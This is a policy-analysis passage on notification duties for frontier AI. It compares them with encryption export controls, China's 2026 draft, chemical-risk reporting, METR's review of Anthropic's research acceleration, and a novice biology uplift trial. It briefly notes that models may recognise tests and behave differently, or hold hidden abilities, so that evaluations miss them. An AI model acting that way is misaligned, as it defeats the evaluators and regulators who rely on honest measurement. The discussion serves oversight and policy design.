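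BIS therefore relies on other features to pick out sensitive products. For equipment that links private networks, the limit is 250 megabits of encrypted data per second, which many home internet connections now exceed. Other triggers depend on the customer, such as when a foreign government orders a customised version. Another trigger directly describes a dangerous ability. It covers encryption products of any key length with "penetration capabilities" that can attack or disrupt networks, and is close to the cyber triggers in AI proposals.

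### One product and its paperwork

Most exporters of encryption use a standing permission called License Exception ENC and never apply for a licence. The conditions depend on the product. For a less sensitive product, the company classifies it itself, starts selling at once and reports it the following year. For a more sensitive product, the company must send BIS a classification request with technical details and, for many customers, wait 30 days before selling. It may also have to report its sales twice a year.

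Suppose a company makes a gateway, a box that connects a firm's offices over an encrypted link. It uses 256-bit AES and handles 200 megabits per second. The company sells it only to businesses under negotiated contracts, so it does not count as a mass-market product. A year later, the company releases a version that handles 400 megabits per second. The dates in this example follow BIS's *§ 740.17 Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*.

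| Date | What the company does | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2026 | Starts exporting the 200-megabit gateway | Nothing yet |
| 1 February 2027 | Files its annual self-classification report | The product and its classification |
| 1 March 2027 | Requests classification of the 400-megabit gateway and starts selling it in Germany | Technical details |
| 31 March 2027 | Starts selling it to private firms in Brazil, if BIS has not objected | Nothing new |
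| 1 August 2027 | Reports its sales for January to June | Buyers' names and addresses, and quantities |

The company can sell in Germany immediately because Germany is on a list of favoured countries. In Brazil, it has to wait 30 days and can then sell if BIS has not responded. The wait can be longer because BIS can put a request on hold while it asks for more information, and the days on hold do not count toward the 30. Anthropic had no such date to plan around when Commerce restricted its models in June 2026.

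If the company later lengthens the key and changes nothing else, it has to tell BIS before exporting the new version but does not have to wait again. If it changes the encryption method, it has to submit a new request. A company with no new self-classified products still has to email every year to confirm that nothing has changed.

Requests and reports also go to an encryption coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. A list of who bought which equipment is obviously useful to an agency that intercepts foreign communications, but the government has published little about how it uses the information. No step in the process involves checking whether a particular buyer has harmed anyone.

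### From munition to ordinary software

In the early 1990s the State Department controlled encryption as a munition, on the same list as tanks and missiles. Companies could easily export products with keys of up to 40 bits but seldom anything stronger. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. In 1995 a French student broke a message from the weaker version in eight days, using the spare time of about 120 computers.

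President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list in late 1996, and by the end of 1998 companies could export 56-bit products to most countries after a single review. By then the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a message encrypted with a 56-bit key in under three days. Foreign companies were already selling stronger products, so the American limits mainly hurt American companies' sales.

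In a large change in January 2000, the government let companies export products with keys of any length to most private customers after a technical review. People who published encryption source code, the human-readable text of a program, no longer needed a licence if they emailed the government its web address or a copy. In October 2000, the government extended this treatment to free programs compiled from such code (Federal Register, 2000). BIS instructions from 2009 required people to send the email by the time they exported the code, which for code on a website meant by the time it went online.

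The government relaxed the rules further over two decades. From 2002, companies could sell mass-market products with keys above 64 bits to most countries without a licence after a 30-day review (Federal Register, 2002). In 2010 BIS replaced the 30-day wait for most of these products with a registration and an annual report. In 2021 it ended the annual report for most of them, along with most of the required emails about source code.

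BIS expected the 2021 changes to reduce emails about source code by 80 per cent and self-classification reports by 60 per cent. About 75 per cent of the self-classification submissions covered only mass-market products, and about 80 per cent of the products in those submissions used standard encryption methods. Multiplying the two gives 60 per cent, so most of the reporting concerned mass-market products with standard encryption.

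The emailed notice shows how long a duty to notify can outlast its usefulness. For 21 years, programmers emailed the government the location of code that was already public on the internet. The email was quick to write, but the code stayed under export control without it, so a volunteer who forgot to send it could have broken the law by publishing. The rule had no expiry date, and officials had little reason to remove it quickly.

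BIS kept the notice for published code that uses "non-standard cryptography", which broadly means methods that no recognised standards body has approved and nobody has published elsewhere. This is a better trigger than key length because the NSA may learn something from a notice about a new method, whereas it already knows how AES works and learns nothing from another product that uses it. The category also stays current without a rule change, because a method drops out once a standards body adopts it.

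Compute thresholds for AI can become outdated in the same way as the 56-bit threshold. As chips get cheaper, more ordinary models will pass 10^26 operations, and their developers will send notices that contain little useful information. Raising the threshold would reduce those notices, but it would also miss more dangerous models, because better algorithms let developers train them with less compute.

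### Bernstein and the right to publish code

The January 2000 rules followed a long court fight over whether the government could require people to get permission to publish code. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had devised. The department classified it as a munition. Bernstein sued in 1995 with the Electronic Frontier Foundation's support, and a federal judge ruled against the State Department's rules and later against the Commerce Department rules that replaced them.

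A panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas precisely to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. A rule that made them get a licence before putting code online was therefore a prior restraint on scientific expression. As the Supreme Court had held in the film censorship case *Freedman v. Maryland*, such a scheme needs strict safeguards, and the panel found that this one lacked them:

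- Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought publication inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, with no narrower standard to limit them.
- They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but the President had no deadline.
- An applicant who lost could not ask a court to review the refusal.

The government argued that it was regulating what the software did, and BIS still makes that argument in its rules. The majority answered that code does not stop being expression because a computer can also run it. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for encrypting messages and that few people used it to exchange ideas. The majority did not hold that all software is speech, and it left open the status of object code, the version that machines run and people can hardly read.

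In September 1999 the full Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, which no longer binds any court. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back to the trial judge, who dismissed it in 2003 after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it also sent its case back because the rules had changed. Neither case produced a lasting appellate ruling on whether the licensing scheme was constitutional.

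A duty to give notice avoids the main faults that the panel found, because the author decides whether and when to publish and officials cannot refuse or delay it. The emailed notice had to contain only a web address or a copy of something already public, and no appeals court ruled on whether even this requirement went too far. It is still open to objection because the author had to tell the government something and could not easily stay anonymous. The law firm Goodwin (2021) called the end of most of these notices "a subtle but important win for free speech".

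The comparison favours an AI notification duty like the one in Moran's bill, which would leave the developer free to release its model. A rule that made a developer wait for an official's approval would be closer to the scheme Bernstein challenged. But his argument might help a developer of open-weight models less than it helped him, because programmers read source code to learn from it and nobody reads billions of weights that way. A report on dangerous capabilities would also have to contain much more than a web address, so a duty to file one could still face the compelled-speech objection to California's law.

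### China's draft of October 2026

China has begun to use export law to collect notices about AI. On 16 October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The public could comment until 15 November, and the ministries are not known to have issued a final list by early December.

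One duty applied immediately and lasts until the final list takes effect. Anyone exporting a listed technology must first register the export on a government website. The duty covers selling the technology to a foreign buyer, licensing it for use abroad, and putting its owner under foreign control. It also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. The exporter must state the recipient, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected value.

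The announcement sets no waiting period, so the interim rule appears to require exporters to notify the government but not to get its permission. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the rule would help the government understand demand for such exports and guard against risks. Exporters must judge for themselves whether the duty covers them, as American companies do when they classify their own encryption.

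According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), the draft would restrict a large model's core technology if the model used at least 10^26 operations in training, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten in capability. The ranking does not become outdated as a fixed number does, but it measures competitive strength more than danger. A model that drops to eleventh place because its rivals have improved can still do everything it could before. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the controls cover tools China considers vital to its security and its competition with Washington, which may explain the use of a ranking.

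Other entries in the draft relate more directly to a danger. They would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict technology that uses AI to help find software flaws.

Technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers is exempt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, below the limit, but its ranking would bring it under the draft if its developer had not published the weights. ERNIE 5.0, a closed model with more than 2 trillion parameters, does not qualify for this exemption. A company that wants to open-source a restricted technology would get simplified licensing, which the ministry says should let it proceed almost as soon as it reports. This resembles the American email notice for source code, although the Chinese procedure still formally requires a licence.

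The exemption makes sense for export control but, like the one for open-weight models in the 2026 American framework, it is less suited to finding dangerous models. The draft also excludes access through apps and programming interfaces, so a company could let foreign customers use a restricted model without this counting as an export. Because the interim duty starts with a planned export, a developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a model it keeps in China has nothing to register.

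## Whether the triggers can be measured, and whether a duty discourages testing

Most AI reporting duties depend on training compute because it is easy to check and developers can calculate it before there is a model to test. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives this as lawmakers' main reason for using compute, but acknowledges that it identifies dangerous systems imperfectly. A trigger based on measured capability would be more directly related to the danger, but the company measuring the capability would usually be the one that has to report it.

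### How well compute tracks danger

Anthropic's recent progress shows that AI capabilities can improve faster without faster growth in training compute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the evaluators confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

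In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) treats capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", which are improvements in method that get more out of each operation. Suppose each used to grow threefold a year, so that the product grew ninefold. If developers then made two years of progress in one, the product would grow 81-fold that year. If compute still grew only threefold, better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of 27. A year later, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations by using 3.7 × 10^24, below even the EU's threshold. At the old pace, it would have needed 3.3 × 10^25.

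These growth rates are invented, and rivals cannot immediately use methods that Anthropic keeps secret. But as methods spread, a fixed threshold misses more of the models that have a given ability.

Developers can also improve a finished model's performance by letting it reason for longer before it answers. That computation happens after training, so it does not count toward the threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations stays below California's threshold however long it reasons. Lawmakers could try to convert reasoning time into an equivalent amount of training, but *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* notes that the conversion rate could differ between tasks. Distilling a small model from a large one creates a similar gap, because the EU does not count the large model's training.

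Compute totals are even harder to compare across fields. A model trained on DNA sequences with 10^23 operations may be more useful to someone designing a virus than a chatbot trained with a hundred times as many. The 2023 executive order had a separate threshold for such models, but the EU and California rules cover only general-purpose ones.

Outsiders cannot easily check how many models meet each threshold, because developers often keep their training compute secret and the European Commission has not named the models that companies have reported to it. The public therefore cannot compare the reported models with the dangerous ones.

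### The defence of compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute as an initial filter. Suppose developers train 100 models in a year, five of them dangerous, and the threshold picks out 20 models, including four of the dangerous ones. The 16 false alarms do little harm if the only consequence is a form and a round of tests. Missing the fifth dangerous model is worse, because nobody will require tests of a model below the threshold.

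Supporters can reply that the models the filter misses usually gain new abilities later than the largest models do. If so, the government will already have heard about those abilities from the biggest developers and can use the time to prepare. In the example above, developers would take about two years at the old pace, and about eight months at the new one, to reduce the compute needed for an ability from 10^26 operations to 10^25. The filter therefore still gives some warning at the new pace, but much less, and none if a dangerous ability appears first in a small specialised model.

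A threshold's effect also depends on what the law requires once a model exceeds it. The EU requires tests of models above its threshold, whereas California mostly lets large developers choose which tests to run.

### What an evaluation can miss or overstate

Testers can miss an ability because they used poor prompts, or because the model recognised the test and behaved differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than the company believes.

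A test can also become too easy: once every new model scores close to the maximum, a high score no longer distinguishes a slightly better model from a far better one. Developers describe a model's tests and safeguards in a document called a system card. According to a post quoted in wunan's shortform on the forum LessWrong, all the tests of AI research ability in one Anthropic system card were close to their ceiling, so they provided little evidence against a dramatic acceleration. The problem has continued. The title of a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

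The opposite error occurs when a model does well on a written test but gives people little practical help. Language models now beat experts on some written biology tests. But a novice in a laboratory also has to handle equipment, keep cells alive, and notice when the model is wrong.

### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly tested how much practical help language models give novices. They randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

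For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant.

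The models seemed to help more with some of the steps. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

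Chat records help explain the modest effect. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the cloning task they often produced incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into capable virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no dangerous help, because so few people in either group finished. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6 per cent. This trial had fewer than 80 in each, so it could easily have missed an increase of that size.

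A company with these results would struggle to decide whether it had to report them under Representative Moran's bill, which covers models that could "materially" help people make weapons. The main result suggests it would not have to, but the cell culture result and the upper end of the pooled range suggest it might.

Trials like this are also too slow to run for every model. This one was scheduled to take almost 24,000 hours of participants' time, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. A developer that waited for the results of such a trial before reporting might have replaced the model by the time they arrived.

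### Thresholds that a developer cannot rule out

Companies have sometimes responded to this uncertainty by applying stricter safeguards without confirming that a model needs them. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards it reserves for models that could significantly help people with basic training make weapons. Anthropic said it had not established that the model had reached that threshold but could no longer clearly rule it out. OpenAI took the same approach to biological risks when it released ChatGPT agent that July, saying it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

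These precautions are compatible with Hong and colleagues' results, since a company can reasonably prepare for an ability that a trial has failed to confirm. But a legal duty like Moran's would start only when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that a model is dangerous. A developer that cannot rule out an ability may not yet believe that the model has it, so the company's own policy could require safeguards before the law requires a report.

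Lawmakers could instead set a notification deadline that runs from the date a developer decides to apply stricter safeguards. The developer will normally have a dated record of that decision, so an official could check whether it met the deadline. But a cautious developer would have to report more often than a careless one, and might become less willing to take precautions.

### How METR measured acceleration at Anthropic

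Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet it. The first is that a single model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress across its models, so that they improve as much in one year as they otherwise would in two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling.

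From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving, using internal test scores, training data and interviews. Its main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

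Most of the METR team concluded that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. They attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, and said this estimate was substantially uncertain.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own work, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Brinsa writes that METR treated this as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had earlier criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

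Both figures can be roughly right because they measure different things. Cotra calculates that if AI alone doubles the pace of progress, compute multipliers must grow about two to three times as fast. In a simple model where researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, researchers' work must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. The required speed-up rises further, to perhaps ten times, as easy discoveries run out. A law that made "accelerating AI research" reportable would have to specify whether it meant the researchers' speed or the models' progress. Anthropic would be far above a fivefold threshold for researchers' speed but far below the same threshold for models' progress.

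### What Anthropic disclosed, and when

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. But in the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and thought the public version understated the acceleration.

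METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had crossed it by November.

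Anthropic's position changed within days. On 2 November it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold. A day later, it told investors that the company had met it, citing its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones.

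These statements are consistent, since the system card was about one model and the filing covered the company's overall progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The public learned of the decision from a filing that Anthropic had to make because it was preparing to sell shares.

### When a legal clock would have started

A law that gave Anthropic seven days to report could have produced very different deadlines, depending on what started the clock.

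| Possible start | What had happened | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2026 | The models that METR later thought might have crossed the threshold existed | 22 July |
| 2 November | Anthropic said it might imminently meet the threshold | 9 November |
| 10 November | Anthropic said it had met the threshold | 17 November |

The first and last deadlines are 118 days apart. To enforce the July deadline, a regulator would have to prove what Anthropic should have concluded from evidence that specialists still interpret differently. If the notification period began only when the company made a formal decision, the start date would be clear, but the company could delay the decision.

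Moran's bill might not cover the case. Its trigger for automated research requires evidence about what a model can do "when unprompted", whereas Anthropic's decision concerned its overall progress and models that did not exist yet.

A law can set a notification deadline that runs from a forecast. In the EU, the deadline starts to run when a developer estimates that a planned training run will pass 10^25 operations. Officials can check that estimate with arithmetic, but they have no comparable formula for how much a future model will speed up research. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders cannot judge the basis for the decision either.

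A lower threshold for reporting would make the exact date less important. If companies had to report once their central estimate of the acceleration reached 1.5, Anthropic would have had to report by August, when its private estimate was just below two. Officials would have had about three months' notice before the company declared that it had met its own threshold. The public would have seen some of the same evidence in September, when, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. A company could still avoid the duty by choosing a method that gave an estimate below 1.5.

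### Why a company might prefer not to know

Reporting duties can also affect whether a company takes a measurement at all. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) models companies that can pay to learn how risky their products are. Once a company has the information, a duty to disclose it is clearly better for consumers. But companies learn more under a voluntary rule, because they can keep silent about bad results. A duty can therefore leave society worse off if it discourages enough research.

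Suppose testing a model would help its developer improve the product, and that this benefit is worth $2 million more than the tests cost. The tests have a 30 per cent chance of finding a dangerous ability, and reporting one would cost the developer $10 million in delays and lost sales. The expected cost of reporting is therefore $3 million, which exceeds the $2 million gain, so a developer that cared only about money would not run the tests.

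With a 10 per cent chance of a finding, the expected cost would be $1 million and the developer would test. The developer would break even at 20 per cent and lose money by testing above that, so in this example the duty discourages testing of the models most likely to be dangerous.

The developer could also test and hide a bad result. The next table shows the expected value of each choice in millions of dollars, assuming that exposure would cost the developer $50 million.

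| Rule | Test and report | Test and hide | Do not test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| Duty, with a 5% chance of exposure | −1 | +1.25 | 0 |
| Duty, with a 30% chance of exposure | −1 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Duty, with a 30% chance of exposure and a report costing $5 million | +0.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Duties to test and report, with a 30% chance of exposure and an expected penalty of $2 million for not testing | −1 | −2.5 | −2 |

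If a duty to notify is weakly enforced, a developer hides its test results. Stronger enforcement deters hiding, but the developer then avoids testing. It tests and reports only when the law makes reporting less burdensome or penalises failure to test.

Real developers have other reasons to test. Customers ask for results, staff care about safety, and a company that ships a dangerous model may be sued. If testing were worth $20 million to the developer, it would test under every rule in the table. A confidential report to the government should also cost the developer less than the public disclosure in Polinsky and Shavell's model, where buyers react to the news. The AI duties are too new for anyone to know how much testing they discourage, if any.

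Polinsky and Shavell find that a duty to disclose doesn't discourage testing under strict liability, which makes a company pay for any harm its product causes, even if it was careful. The company then neither gains nor loses by revealing the risk. Strict liability seems unlikely to work for the worst AI risks, because no company could pay for the harm a pandemic causes.

### A duty to test, and protection for reports

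A duty to test deters developers from choosing to remain ignorant of a model's capabilities if the penalty is large enough. In the example, a $1 million fine, California's maximum for one violation, would at best leave the developer indifferent between testing and not testing.

The developer could also choose a weak test. A test with a 3 per cent chance of finding the ability, instead of 30 per cent, would reduce the expected cost of reporting from $3 million to $300,000. Lawmakers who require testing therefore also need to set standards for it, including how hard testers must try to bring out an ability and whether they get a version of the model without safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice has such rules.

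Protection for reports reduces the losses a company risks by reporting honestly. Moran's bill would stop most uses of a report against the company that filed it. If legal risk made up half of the $10 million, that protection could be enough to make testing worthwhile. But it would not compensate a company for a delayed launch, and much of the cost would remain if the government could still restrict the model.

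Whistleblower protection makes it riskier for a company to hide test results, because the people who run a test know the result and can report it. On its own, the protection could lead a company to avoid testing instead, as in the third row of the table. It is more useful when combined with a duty to test, because employees can then also report that the company skipped a test or deliberately ran a poor one.

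### Late reports from the chemical industry

American chemical companies have had a similar duty since the 1970s. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, in the U.S. Code (2023), applies when a company obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. The company must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency, unless it knows that the agency already has the information. A worrying animal study can trigger this duty, even if the chemical has never hurt a person.

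The duty depends on what the information reasonably supports, so a company cannot avoid it by declining to draw a conclusion. Representative Obernolte's FRONTIER Act uses a similar standard for AI incidents. But "substantial risk" is vague, and companies judged for themselves whether their studies showed it, while the government did not know which studies existed.

In 1991, companies that joined the EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* agreed to search their files for studies they should have submitted, and in return knew in advance what penalties they would face. They handed over thousands of late reports.

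Those reports show that a duty triggered by a discovery can fail for years without the regulator noticing. They do not show how many companies acted in bad faith, because some probably read "substantial risk" narrowly, and others may have submitted doubtful studies to be safe. The programme also suggests that predictable penalties can lead companies to report information they had not reported under the threat of an open-ended fine. The agency has since built on that idea in its *Enforcement Response Policy* for these reporting rules, which takes account of a general policy that reduces penalties for companies that find and disclose their own violations.

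The late reports are weak evidence against the fear that duties stop companies from testing. They show that companies ran many studies while the duty was in force. But the companies had other reasons to study their chemicals, such as protecting workers and satisfying other regulators, and they had not borne the full burden of reporting. There is also no way to count the studies they chose not to run.

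### What outside evaluators can add

An outside evaluator can catch errors that a company has little reason to correct. METR, for example, found that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration. It had also concluded that the February report did not adequately support its own finding of low risk. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

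But METR worked by invitation, and a company that wanted to hide something could invite no one. Anthropic could also decline METR's requests for information, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. The terms were even tighter for an earlier assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions.

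In the November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on it. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable objection to publishing them, but a much weaker one to giving them to a government in confidence. A law could require companies to send officials the unredacted assessment, as the FRONTIER Act would for the audits of the largest developers. The government would then have to protect information that competitors would want.
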